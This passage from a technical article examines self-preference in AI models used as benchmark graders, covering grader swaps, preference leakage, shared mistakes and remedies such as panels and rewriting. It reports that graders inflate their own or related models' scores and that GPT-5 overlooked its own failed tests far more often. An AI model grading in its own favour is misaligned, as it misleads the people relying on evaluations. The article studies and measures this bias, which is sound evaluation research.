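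## Testing whether favouritism changes the order

A lead in a model-graded ranking can be trusted only if it is larger than the plausible bias and the measurement error combined. Even a slight bias can reverse the order of two models that are nearly level, though a heavily biased grader can still rank the right model first if that model is far ahead.

### How large a lead has to be

The rule can be written as an inequality:

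*lead > plausible bias in the leader's favour + margin of error of the lead*

Suppose Alder grades 500 answers each from itself, Birch and Elm on a scale of 0 to 100, and favouritism raises its own average by 4 points.

| Candidate | Score from Alder | Score without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 78 | 74 |
| Elm | 76 | 76 |
| Birch | 63 | 63 |

Alder's 15-point lead over Birch shrinks to 11 without the bias, so the order stands. Its 2-point lead over Elm becomes a 2-point deficit.

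The margin of error comes from the choice of questions. To estimate it, subtract one candidate's score from the other's on every question and find the standard deviation *s* of those differences. With *n* questions, the 95% margin is:

*margin = 1.96 × s / √n*

If *s* is 35 points, 500 questions give a margin of 3.1 points. Alder's lead must then exceed 7.1 points (4 + 3.1), and its lead over Birch easily does. Elm's corrected lead over Alder is only 2 points, which is smaller than the margin, so the two are best reported as tied.

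Quadrupling the benchmark to 2,000 questions would halve the margin of error to about 1.5 points, but Alder's bias would still be 4 points. A large benchmark can therefore rank the models in the wrong order even when its scores are precise.

A grader's bias casts doubt on a model's lead only if it favours that model. If Elm had been the grader and still put Alder first, its favouritism would have made Alder's lead look too small. In head-to-head comparisons, each win that Alder wrongly awards itself is also a loss for Elm, so the gap between them grows by twice as much as Alder's win rate. A bias that raises Alder's win rate against Elm from 50% to 54% lowers Elm's to 46%, which creates a gap of 8 points.

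The best figure for the bias is the upper end of a range measured on the same answers. If no such range is available, results from other benchmarks give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. For example, GPT-5 gave its own answers a 4.6-point bonus on HealthBench, and older open-source graders favoured models from their own family by 6.7 points.

### The same grader can change its mind

Part of the measurement error comes from the grader. Developers usually fix its version and set its temperature to zero, so it always picks the most likely next word, and they expect the same input to produce the same verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, September 2026) reported that the same input often produces different verdicts even with these settings.

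Four graders each judged the same stored answers from ten candidate models ten times. They compared each answer with one from a fixed older model, using the 500 difficult user requests in Arena-Hard and the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2. The flip rate in the table is the chance that two runs of the same grader reach different verdicts on the same comparison. The last column gives the number of adjacent pairs in the ranking that were too close to separate statistically.

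| Grader | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Unresolved neighbours, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 7 of 9 |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, which were probably the closest calls, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time.

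Most of this noise averages out over a benchmark. Ignoring ties, the flip rate follows the same formula as reversals between swapped answers, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. A rate of 4.94% therefore means an average variance of 0.0247. Over 500 questions, that gives a standard error of √(0.0247 / 500), or 0.7 percentage points, for one candidate's win rate and 1.0 for the difference between two candidates. The 95% margin on that difference from rerunning alone is about 2 points, and averaging five runs would reduce it to 0.9.

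The variation between reruns is too small to disturb a clear lead, and each of the four graders kept the same candidate in first place throughout. The order of closely matched models was less stable. When Sonnet 4.5 graded Arena-Hard, at least 51% of pairs of runs had different models in the top three. Gemini always kept the same top three, but in four of ten AlpacaEval runs it reversed Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, whose win rates were 0.3 points apart.

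Adding questions would help these rankings more than adding reruns. When Ayyagari removed the variation between runs from the analysis, the number of unresolved neighbours on Arena-Hard fell by one with Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and stayed the same with the others. The verdicts used in the formula above already contain rerun noise, so there is no need to add it to the margin.

Haiku almost never changed its verdicts, but it could have repeated the same biased verdict ten times. Changing the grader exposes that kind of error, and in this study it also changed the rankings much more than rerunning the same grader did. On Arena-Hard, two Gemini runs ordered an average of about one of the 45 pairs of candidates differently. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 differed on about eight pairs, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 on about thirteen.

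One of these disagreements looks like self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3 235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude graders ranked Qwen higher. However, a length limit had cut off some of the longer answers, and some graders may have penalised this more than others.

### How to swap the grader

A grader swap shows how much of a lead depends on who graded it. It takes five steps:

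1. **Reuse the original answers.** New answers would differ for reasons unrelated to grading. The questions, instructions, criteria and order of presentation should also stay the same.
2. **Regrade all the close candidates on the same questions.** Include one or two clearly weaker models to check that the new grader can tell good answers from bad.
3. **Use at least two new graders.** They should be unrelated to the leader and, if possible, to the runner-up.
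4. **Rerun the original grader.** This shows how much the results change when nothing but chance is involved.
5. **Compare the order, the size of each lead and the verdicts on individual questions.**

Regrading only the leader does not work, because graders use the same scale differently. On MT-Bench, where graders score answers from 1 to 10, Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the ten candidates an average of 9.58, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64. If Sonnet regraded only the leader from Gemini's ranking, that model would seem much worse because Sonnet gives lower scores.

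The order is the easiest result to report but the least informative, because a candidate can lose most of its lead without the order changing. Verdicts on individual questions help explain why a lead changed. Even frequent disagreements between two graders cancel out if they go equally in both directions for every candidate, but they bias the result if the original grader is more generous mainly to one candidate.

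A replacement grader can have favourites too. The lead that any grader reports is:

*reported lead = true lead + bias toward the leader − bias toward the runner-up*

Subtracting one grader's reported lead from another's removes the true lead and leaves the difference between their biases. Suppose Alder and Elm are equally good and each adds 4 points to its own score. Each then leads by 4 points under its own grading, so switching graders changes the result by 8 points, twice the bias of either. A neutral outside grader, such as Cedar, would report a tie, and comparing either model's grading with Cedar's would give the correct bias of 4 points.

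Swapping graders, like peer consensus, does not detect a preference that the graders share. It also cannot remove an advantage that a candidate gained because a related model wrote the questions or the criteria.

### A lead that shrank and another that reversed

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one conversation, a user finishes the paperwork for an art installation and mentions loading the car after work. A reply that only wishes the user luck fails, while one that offers a packing list based on earlier details passes. A pass earns 1 point, a partial pass 0.5 and a fail 0. This example comes from the "recovery" part of the test, in which the user has already said that the task is complete.

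OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and graded the replies of 16 candidates, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. To check for favouritism, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade seven of the candidates on 50 of the 198 conversations. The table gives the recovery scores as percentages, with the second-place scores calculated from the leads.

| Grader | GPT-5.5 | Second place | Lead |
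|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 27.5 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5 came first every time, but its lead was 17 to 21 points smaller when other graders replaced GPT-5.4. General leniency cannot explain the change, because the second-place score hardly moved. GPT-5.4 specifically gave GPT-5.5 much higher scores than the other graders did.

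Harfi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 really leads on recovery, and they treat the two smaller leads as more conservative estimates. But the smaller leads do not pass the rule. The overall scores in this check have 95% margins of error of about 6 to 7 points, based on roughly 160 replies per candidate. Recovery accounts for just under a third of the replies, so its margins of error should be nearly twice as wide, at around 11 points. All three graders also judged the same 50 conversations, so their agreement does not reduce the uncertainty from using so few conversations.

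The swap cannot show whether Claude and Kimi were too harsh on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 was too generous. GPT-5.4 agreed fairly well with people on recovery, matching the majority verdict on 72% of 18 replies. The researchers did not compare Claude's or Kimi's verdicts with human ones. Across all parts of the test, 45 replies had a human majority verdict, and only seven of those came from GPT-5.5.

On the overall score, the winner did change. The table gives four of the seven candidates.

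| Candidate | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 | Graded by Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.5 leads Qwen by 7.1 points when GPT-5.4 is the grader, but trails it by 0.9 points with Claude and 4.8 with Kimi. Claude and Kimi are the better graders for this comparison because they are unrelated to either model. But their margins are too small to establish that Qwen is ahead, so the safest conclusion is that the test does not show which model is better.

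Harfi and colleagues found no sign that any grader was systematically biased against a particular developer, but their scores suggest that each grader favoured its own developer. GPT-5.5 received its highest score from GPT-5.4, and Claude and Kimi each received their highest scores from themselves. These scores were higher than the average from the other two graders by about 7 points for GPT-5.5, 5 for Claude and 7 for Kimi. Differences in leniency explain little of these gaps, because the three graders' averages over all seven candidates were within 1 point of one another.

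The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude shows why the choice of replacement grader matters. GPT-5.5 leads by 11.4 points when GPT-5.4 grades and by 0.4 when Claude grades, but Claude is one of the two models being compared. GPT-5.5 leads by 0.5 points when Kimi, the only outside grader for this pair, grades.

### Identical orders on a business benchmark

Replacing the grader on another benchmark left the ranking unchanged. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) describes BusinessCaseBench, a benchmark of 615 questions about business-school cases. The grader, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks each answer against a list of criteria drawn from the instructor's written solution, such as whether it gives the correct size of a market.

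The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini regrade every answer from three candidates. All three graders put them in the same order:

| Candidate | Original score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4 | 87.1–89.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 85.8–88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6 | 80.0–83.4 |

Agreement on the order of three candidates is weak evidence. Gemini was 5.6 points behind second place, so only the order of Claude and GPT was in doubt. If the two replacement graders had each ordered Claude and GPT by coin toss, both would have matched the original grader a quarter of the time.

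The size of the lead is more informative. Patel and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.999 between the graders' scores for the three candidates. Correlations over three points are usually high, but a grader that scored Claude and GPT equally would have reduced the figure to about 0.986, and one that reversed their scores to about 0.945. If the gap between second and third place stayed at 5.6 points, correlations this high mean that Claude's lead stayed between roughly 0.8 and 1.7 points. Each candidate had a grader from its own family, so a strong family preference in any grader should have made the graders' scores differ more.

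Claude's lead is still uncertain because it is only 1.2 points and the two models' ranges overlap considerably. All the graders used the same 615 questions, so swapping graders can show that the lead did not depend on the grader, but not that it would hold on different questions.

The graders agreed much less on individual questions, ranking all three candidates in the same order on only 35% of them. These disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages.

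The way a benchmark combines scores on its criteria can also reverse a close result. The researchers later tested Claude Fable 5. When answers could earn partial credit, it scored 88.0, just behind Sonnet 4.6. When an answer counted only if it met every criterion, Fable 5 led by 50.9% to 49.6%. Both differences are too small to show which model is better.

### Small biases and large gaps in safety tests

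The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* shows that a real bias can leave most of a ranking intact. Comparing failure rates grader by grader revealed no strong preference for models from the grader's own family, but a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts found a modest one. After adjusting for each grader's strictness and each candidate's overall record, the odds of a reply being marked unacceptable were about 30% lower when the grader came from the same family as the candidate. A reply with a 30% chance of failing under an unrelated grader would have about a 23% chance under a related one.

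The final verdict combines scores from three graders, with weights of 70% for Claude Opus 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers chose the weights that brought the combined verdict closest to human verdicts.

| Candidate | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% |
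| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% |

Favouritism does not seem to explain Opus 4.6's high rank, although Claude has a heavy weight on the panel and Claude models hold the first two places. If the final verdicts on Opus were as lenient as the regression suggests, its failure rate without the bias would be about 10%, still less than half of GPT-5.5's. Opus also remained near the top when the researchers left its scores out of the panel. GPT-5.4 came last even though it was one of the graders, so favouritism could only have improved its result.

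The order of Gemini, Grok and Kimi is much less secure, because only 1.7 points separate them. Gemini is the only one of the three with a related grader on the panel. That grader's 5% weight limits its effect, but if it had been the only grader, an average preference for its own family would have been more than enough to put Gemini ahead.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the grader's influence in a different way. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. An agent should carry out one version in each pair and stop or ask a question in the other, for example because the instructions conflict. It earns credit only if it handles both correctly.

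In 131 pairs, the task is to change something, such as deleting a file. A script checks whether the agent took the critical action, and GPT-5.4 checks whether its final message reports acting or declining. Both checks must have the right result, so an agent that deleted a file when it should have stopped fails even if the grader favours it. The other 132 pairs ask only for information, and GPT-5.4 alone grades them. The paired design still gives some protection, because a grader that too often read a model's messages as refusals would help that model on one version of a task and hurt it on the other.

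Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with 59.5% of pairs correct, ahead of seven OpenAI models, including the grader. A preference for OpenAI's models could only have reduced Gemini's measured lead over them. It could still have changed the order lower in the ranking, for instance between an OpenAI model and a close rival from Anthropic.

### Why some rankings survive a swap

The grader mattered much more to Harfi and colleagues' results than to Patel and colleagues', and one possible reason is that Patel and colleagues used more objective criteria. Checking whether an answer gives the market size in the instructor's solution leaves less room for taste than judging whether a reply adds useful "forward-looking value". Both benchmarks use written criteria, so a rubric alone is not enough. It probably matters more whether the grader can check a criterion against something outside its own judgement.

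Other differences between the two studies could also explain the result, since one regraded 50 conversations and the other 615 questions, with different graders and candidates. To isolate the effect of objective criteria, researchers would need to grade the same answers against both vague and precise criteria, swapping graders under each. Precise criteria don't guarantee fair grading either, since GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failed programming tests as those of unrelated models.

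The gap between candidates had a clearer effect. In the child-safety results, family preference could not threaten a lead of more than 14 points, but it would be a serious problem for a gap of 1.7 points. A benchmark can therefore be reliable for one decision and useless for another, and anyone who calls its ranking "robust" should specify which places in the ranking they mean.

### Applying the rule to a current index

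The Artificial Analysis index is only partly exposed to graders' preferences, because the tests that depend on a model's judgement make up 35% of its weight. If favouritism adds the same number of points to a candidate's score on all of them, the effect on the index is:

*change in the index = 0.35 × average favouritism on the judged tests*

Dividing a lead by 0.35 gives the favouritism needed to erase it.

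| Lead on the index | Favouritism needed on the judged tests |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.9 points |
| 2 points | 5.7 points |
| 3 points | 8.6 points |
| 5 points | 14.3 points |

These figures are approximate, because one of the judged tests uses Elo ratings, which don't convert directly into percentage points. They also leave out sampling error, so a safe lead must be larger still.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was 3 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index and 5 ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which were tied. Favouritism would have to average more than 14 points to explain Opus's lead over those three. That is more than most biases measured so far, though less than the change in GPT-5.5's lead on recovery. Favouritism averaging only 5.7 points, an ordinary amount, would explain Kimi's 2-point lead over the same three models, but the graders would have to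 favour Kimi. A preference for models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would have reduced that lead.

This index cannot rank the three tied models. Rounding could hide a real difference of almost a point between their scores, and favouritism of less than 3 points on the judged tests could create or remove a difference of that size. The index's three-grader panels reduce the risk. If a panel averages its graders' scores, one grader's bias of 6 points falls to 2 on a judged test and to 0.7 on the index.

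The same thresholds apply to later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and newer versions of Gemini 4, as long as the index keeps these weights. A gap of 1 or 2 points between them is too small to show which is better. Anyone choosing between them can recalculate the ranking using only the tests that scripts grade or that have known answers, which make up the other 65% of the index. If the order changes, the lead may come from the graders' preferences or from a real difference in open-ended work, which only the judged tests measure. Swapping the graders on those tests can help show which.

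## Choosing graders and reducing their favouritism

Excluding the candidates from the grading removes the most obvious source of favouritism. But a grader can still be connected to a candidate in ways that their names and developers don't reveal. It may have generated the candidate's training data, or it may make the same mistakes as the candidate. Other remedies, such as hiding which model wrote an answer, reduce only some kinds of favouritism, and a few can make a ranking worse.

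### Graders favour models trained on their output

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers that a stronger model, the teacher, has written. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed, a grader tends to favour a student if the grader or one of its relatives was the teacher. They call this preference leakage and distinguish three ways in which the grader and the teacher can be related:

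- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developer built it from the other model or trained it on that model's answers.
- They belong to the same family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do.

In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that no earlier teacher had influenced the students. The three teachers then graded the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

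For each student, the leakage score compares two graders, its own teacher and its rival's teacher:

*leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers*

The score for a pair of students is the average of their two figures. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher grades and 38% when the other teacher does.

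| Teachers, also used as graders | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. The formula only measures how much two graders disagree, so the scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair to each other's students. If both graders prefer similar answers, each could overrate both students by the same amount.

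Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and grader, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between grader and teacher | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student wrote the training data for a second student, and the original teacher graded the result. The preference was almost as strong after this extra step. The low figure for older relatives is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also weaker graders, and random errors would hide some of their favouritism.

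Leakage grew with the share of training data that the teacher wrote, and Li and colleagues found no share below which it disappeared. It was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teacher only chose between existing answers for the student to learn from. Leakage was higher on writing and programming questions than on mathematical ones.

There is less evidence from public rankings. AlpacaEval 2 uses a version of GPT-4 as its grader, while LMArena ranks models by people's votes on their answers. Three Vicuna models, early open-source models trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on LMArena. Differences this small could have other causes, such as answer length.

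Developers rarely disclose their training data, so reading the documentation cannot rule out a connection between the grader and the candidate. Anyone who suspects one can regrade the candidate with models from several other developers and check whether its score falls with all of them.

### Outside graders can share a candidate's mistakes

A grader can also favour a model that it had no part in training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that graders give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes. They measure similarity on multiple-choice questions:

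*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Observed agreement is how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. If the accuracies are *a* and *b*, and each question has *k* options:

*chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)*

Suppose Alder and Cedar each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they both answer 70 questions correctly and choose the same wrong option on another 6, they agree on 76, and their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.31. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, but this simpler version works when a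 developer hides those probabilities.

Thirty-nine models each answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. Nine graders marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader.

A model's score had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the grader. Accuracy explains part of this, but after the researchers adjusted for it, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every grader. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

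A grader can show this favouritism without preferring anyone's style, because without an answer key it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. An outside grader removes the direct conflict of interest, but it doesn't help with mistakes that the grader shares with one candidate. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes it harder to find a grader whose mistakes are independent of the candidates'.

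Someone comparing Alder with Elm could measure how similar Cedar, a possible grader, is to each of them on a multiple-choice test in the same subject. Cedar is a better choice if the two similarity figures are close, because favouring both candidates equally leaves the gap between their scores unchanged.

### Do graders recognise their own answers?

One explanation for self-preference is that a grader favours text it recognises as its own. The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own news summaries. After training on 500 articles, both did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

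The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or readability of two summaries. These models fit the same linear relationship, which suggests that training alone did not create it. Training also had not improved the models' own summaries, so better quality could not justify a stronger preference for them.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this still does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. Both tests ask a model to choose one of two summaries, so a model that has learned to choose its own in the first test might carry that response over to the second.

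Later studies also cast doubt on whether models can recognise their own writing. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten leading models, which tended to choose the answer they judged best, whoever had written it. A model could therefore be identifying a text as its own because it prefers it, rather than the reverse.

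*Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their answers were close to random guesses. Llama 3 8B had seemed good at telling its own text from other models' text, but *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that this ability mostly disappeared once the texts were the same length.

Preference leakage also seems to occur even when graders don't recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the graders to identify those answers, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, roughly what guessing would produce.

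### Text that is easy to predict

Another explanation is that graders favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Language models generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word, so researchers can measure how predictable a passage is to a given model. They call this measure perplexity, and it is low for predictable text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight graders for self-preference on conversations in which people had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This was the largest gap among the eight graders.

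Wataoka and colleagues then compared answers by perplexity. Most graders chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. In four of the six models tested, this tendency was about equally strong whether or not the grader had written one of the answers. They couldn't test GPT-4 this way because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

A September 2026 study by Awuni and colleagues partly supports this explanation. Graders gave each word or word part an average probability of about 50% in answers from their own model family, compared with 25% in answers from other families. The odds that a grader would support a candidate were about 35% higher if the two shared a family, and about 12% higher after the researchers adjusted for predictability. Predictability therefore accounts statistically for much of the preference, but this kind of analysis cannot show that it causes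 the preference.

Other results also suggest that predictability doesn't fully explain favouritism. Among the most predictable programs, the open-source graders that Pombal and colleagues tested were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own work as in that of unrelated models. On medical answers, the ratio was only 1.03. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, with an absolute value of about 0.3 to 0.4, between predictability and a grader's preference between answers in different languages.

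Graders may also favour text written by language models in general. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one in 77% to 95% of cases, compared with 36% for human judges.

After accounting for how much each text appealed to all five models, Żatuchin found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have missed an effect smaller than about 3 points, which would still matter when candidates are close. The models also never had to choose between their own text and another model's. But the result suggests that graders from different developers can agree with one another and still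 disagree with people.

### Removing names does not hide the author

Labels naming who wrote an answer can affect a grader's scores even when the answer stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, graders gave their own work an average of 5.16 when a label correctly identified it as theirs, and 4.60 when the label attributed it to someone else. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one of two sets of news articles.

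Removing names prevents this effect and takes almost no effort. But most of the graders described so far never saw any names, and many still favoured themselves. Wording, layout and opinions remain in the text. Li and colleagues trained a small program to identify which of three teachers had trained the model that wrote an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A grader can respond to the same features without being able to name the model that wrote the answer.

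The main remedies go further than removing names, but each deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grader | A grader's preference for its own answers | None, if a capable one is available | Hidden connections and shared mistakes |
| Panel from several developers | The influence of any one grader | One more grading run for each added member | Errors that the members share |
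| Rewriting answers | Preference for a familiar style | One rewriting step per answer | The grader may still prefer answers it agrees with |
| Several question writers | The advantage of writing the questions | More text to generate and check | Favouritism in grading remains |
| Asking the grader to review its verdict | Biases that the instructions describe | At least one more step per verdict | Little evidence that it reduces self-preference |

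### Outside graders and panels

The best grader for two closely matched candidates can do the task itself and is no more closely connected to one candidate than to the other. A grader from the same developer as both candidates can be acceptable if it favours them equally, but this needs checking. In the leakage experiment, graders from the teachers' own generation favoured the students more than older graders from the same families did, so a grader might be closer to one generation of its family than to another.

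If the best available graders are all among the models being ranked, the usual alternative is a panel. The idea goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which replaced one large grader with several smaller ones from different model families. Across six datasets, the panel performed better than the large grader and showed less bias toward its members' own answers, at less than a seventh of the cost. That saving came from using small models, and a panel of three frontier models costs about three times as much as one.

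Averaging reduces favouritism in a predictable way. If a panel has *m* members and the two candidates are among them:

*error in the gap = (first candidate's bonus to itself − second candidate's bonus to itself) / m*

Suppose a panel of Alder, Elm and Cedar compares Alder with Elm, and Alder and Elm each add 6 points to their own scores. Both candidates gain 2 points on the panel's average, so the gap between them is correct. If Birch replaces Elm on the panel, only Alder gets a bonus, and its average rises 2 points relative to Elm's. The safest panel therefore includes graders related to both candidates or to neither. A larger panel can also leave out the votes of related graders in each comparison.

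The regression in *CAREBench* can also adjust each candidate's result for family preference. It uses a single figure for all graders, so it would correct too little for a strongly biased grader and too much for a fair one.

Averaging graders' scores does not remove errors they all make. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored ten models' diagnoses for 300 patients. The panel generally agreed with medical experts but was consistently stricter. This would not change the models' order if the panel was equally strict with all ten, but a shared preference for one model's style could. Shared mistakes also seem to have limited the five-family committee described earlier.

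Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a grader's vote less weight when an answer is especially predictable to that grader. They did not test the idea, and the method requires probabilities that developers of closed models often withhold.

### Disguising who wrote an answer

Changing only a few words in an answer can reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five models on multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained why, then graded its own answer against another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the grader's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

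In one experiment, an unrelated model chose two words in the grader's answer and replaced them with synonyms. The graders then recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often. The same edits had much less effect when a grader compared two other models' answers, and people judged the original and edited versions to be equally good. The edits are therefore unlikely to have worked simply by damaging the text.

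A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When each grader rewrote its rival's answer in its own style, it became more likely to choose its own wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the grader choosing the answer it agreed with once both had the same style. Alternatively, a model may explain an answer less convincingly when it judges that answer to be wrong.

Rewriting answers cannot remove a grader's preference for those it agrees with unless it changes what the answers say. For factual questions, a more direct solution is to use an answer key or a grader that can solve the problem.

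Having an outside model rewrite both answers works better, but results are still mixed. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* found that putting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Li and colleagues had a small Qwen model remove features of style, layout or wording from the students' answers. Neutralising style reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but between Llama and Gemini only from 18.8% to 14.6%. In a separate test against human verdicts, rewriting did not help.

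Rewriting adds a step for every answer, and it can correct mistakes or introduce new ones. It is unsuitable when style is part of what the benchmark measures, as in creative writing. Anyone who tries it should use one unrelated model to rewrite every candidate's answers and check a sample of the rewritten answers against the originals.

### Sharing the question writing

When candidate models write the questions, having several of them contribute can dilute each one's advantage. Yuan and colleagues developed a method called Silencer for questions with fixed answers. To measure a model's advantage, or bias, they divide its score by the average score of a group of reference models, once on questions it wrote and once on questions people wrote, then subtract the second result from the first. With a bias of 0.10, a model that scores average on the human-written questions scores 10% above average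 on its own.

Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. A model that writes an incorrect answer into the key is likely to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the benchmark then marks it correct. This accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the model choosing topics that suited it and, to a lesser extent, from its writing style.

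Silencer has four steps:

1. Each model combines the topics that all the question writers have suggested and writes questions from the combined list.
2. The models rephrase one another's questions.
3. Each model checks its answer key against the other models' answers.
4. The method pools the questions, taking more from writers whose results agree with those of the pool as a whole.

Across three types of task, the method reduced the average bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between the models' scores on the generated questions and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers usually charge for.

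Most of the improvement came from pooling. In mathematics, the first three steps reduced the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling equal numbers of questions from each writer then reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the shares reduced it to 0.014. With equal shares, the bias fell from 0.031 for three writers to 0.008 for seven. A developer who can't implement the full method could therefore get much of the benefit by pooling questions from several models.

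Pooling can still be unfair to candidates that write no questions. If Alder writes a third of the questions and Elm writes none, Alder keeps about a third of its original advantage over Elm. The close candidates should all contribute equally or not at all. Wrong answer keys also remain a problem, because checking them raised their accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The diversity filter described earlier addresses repetitive questions, but not wrong answers.

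### Asking graders to correct themselves

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested two sets of instructions for reducing a grader's bias without extra training. In one, the researchers warned the grader about a particular bias before it graded. In the other, the grader reached a verdict, checked it for signs of the bias, and then reconsidered. The graders were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B.

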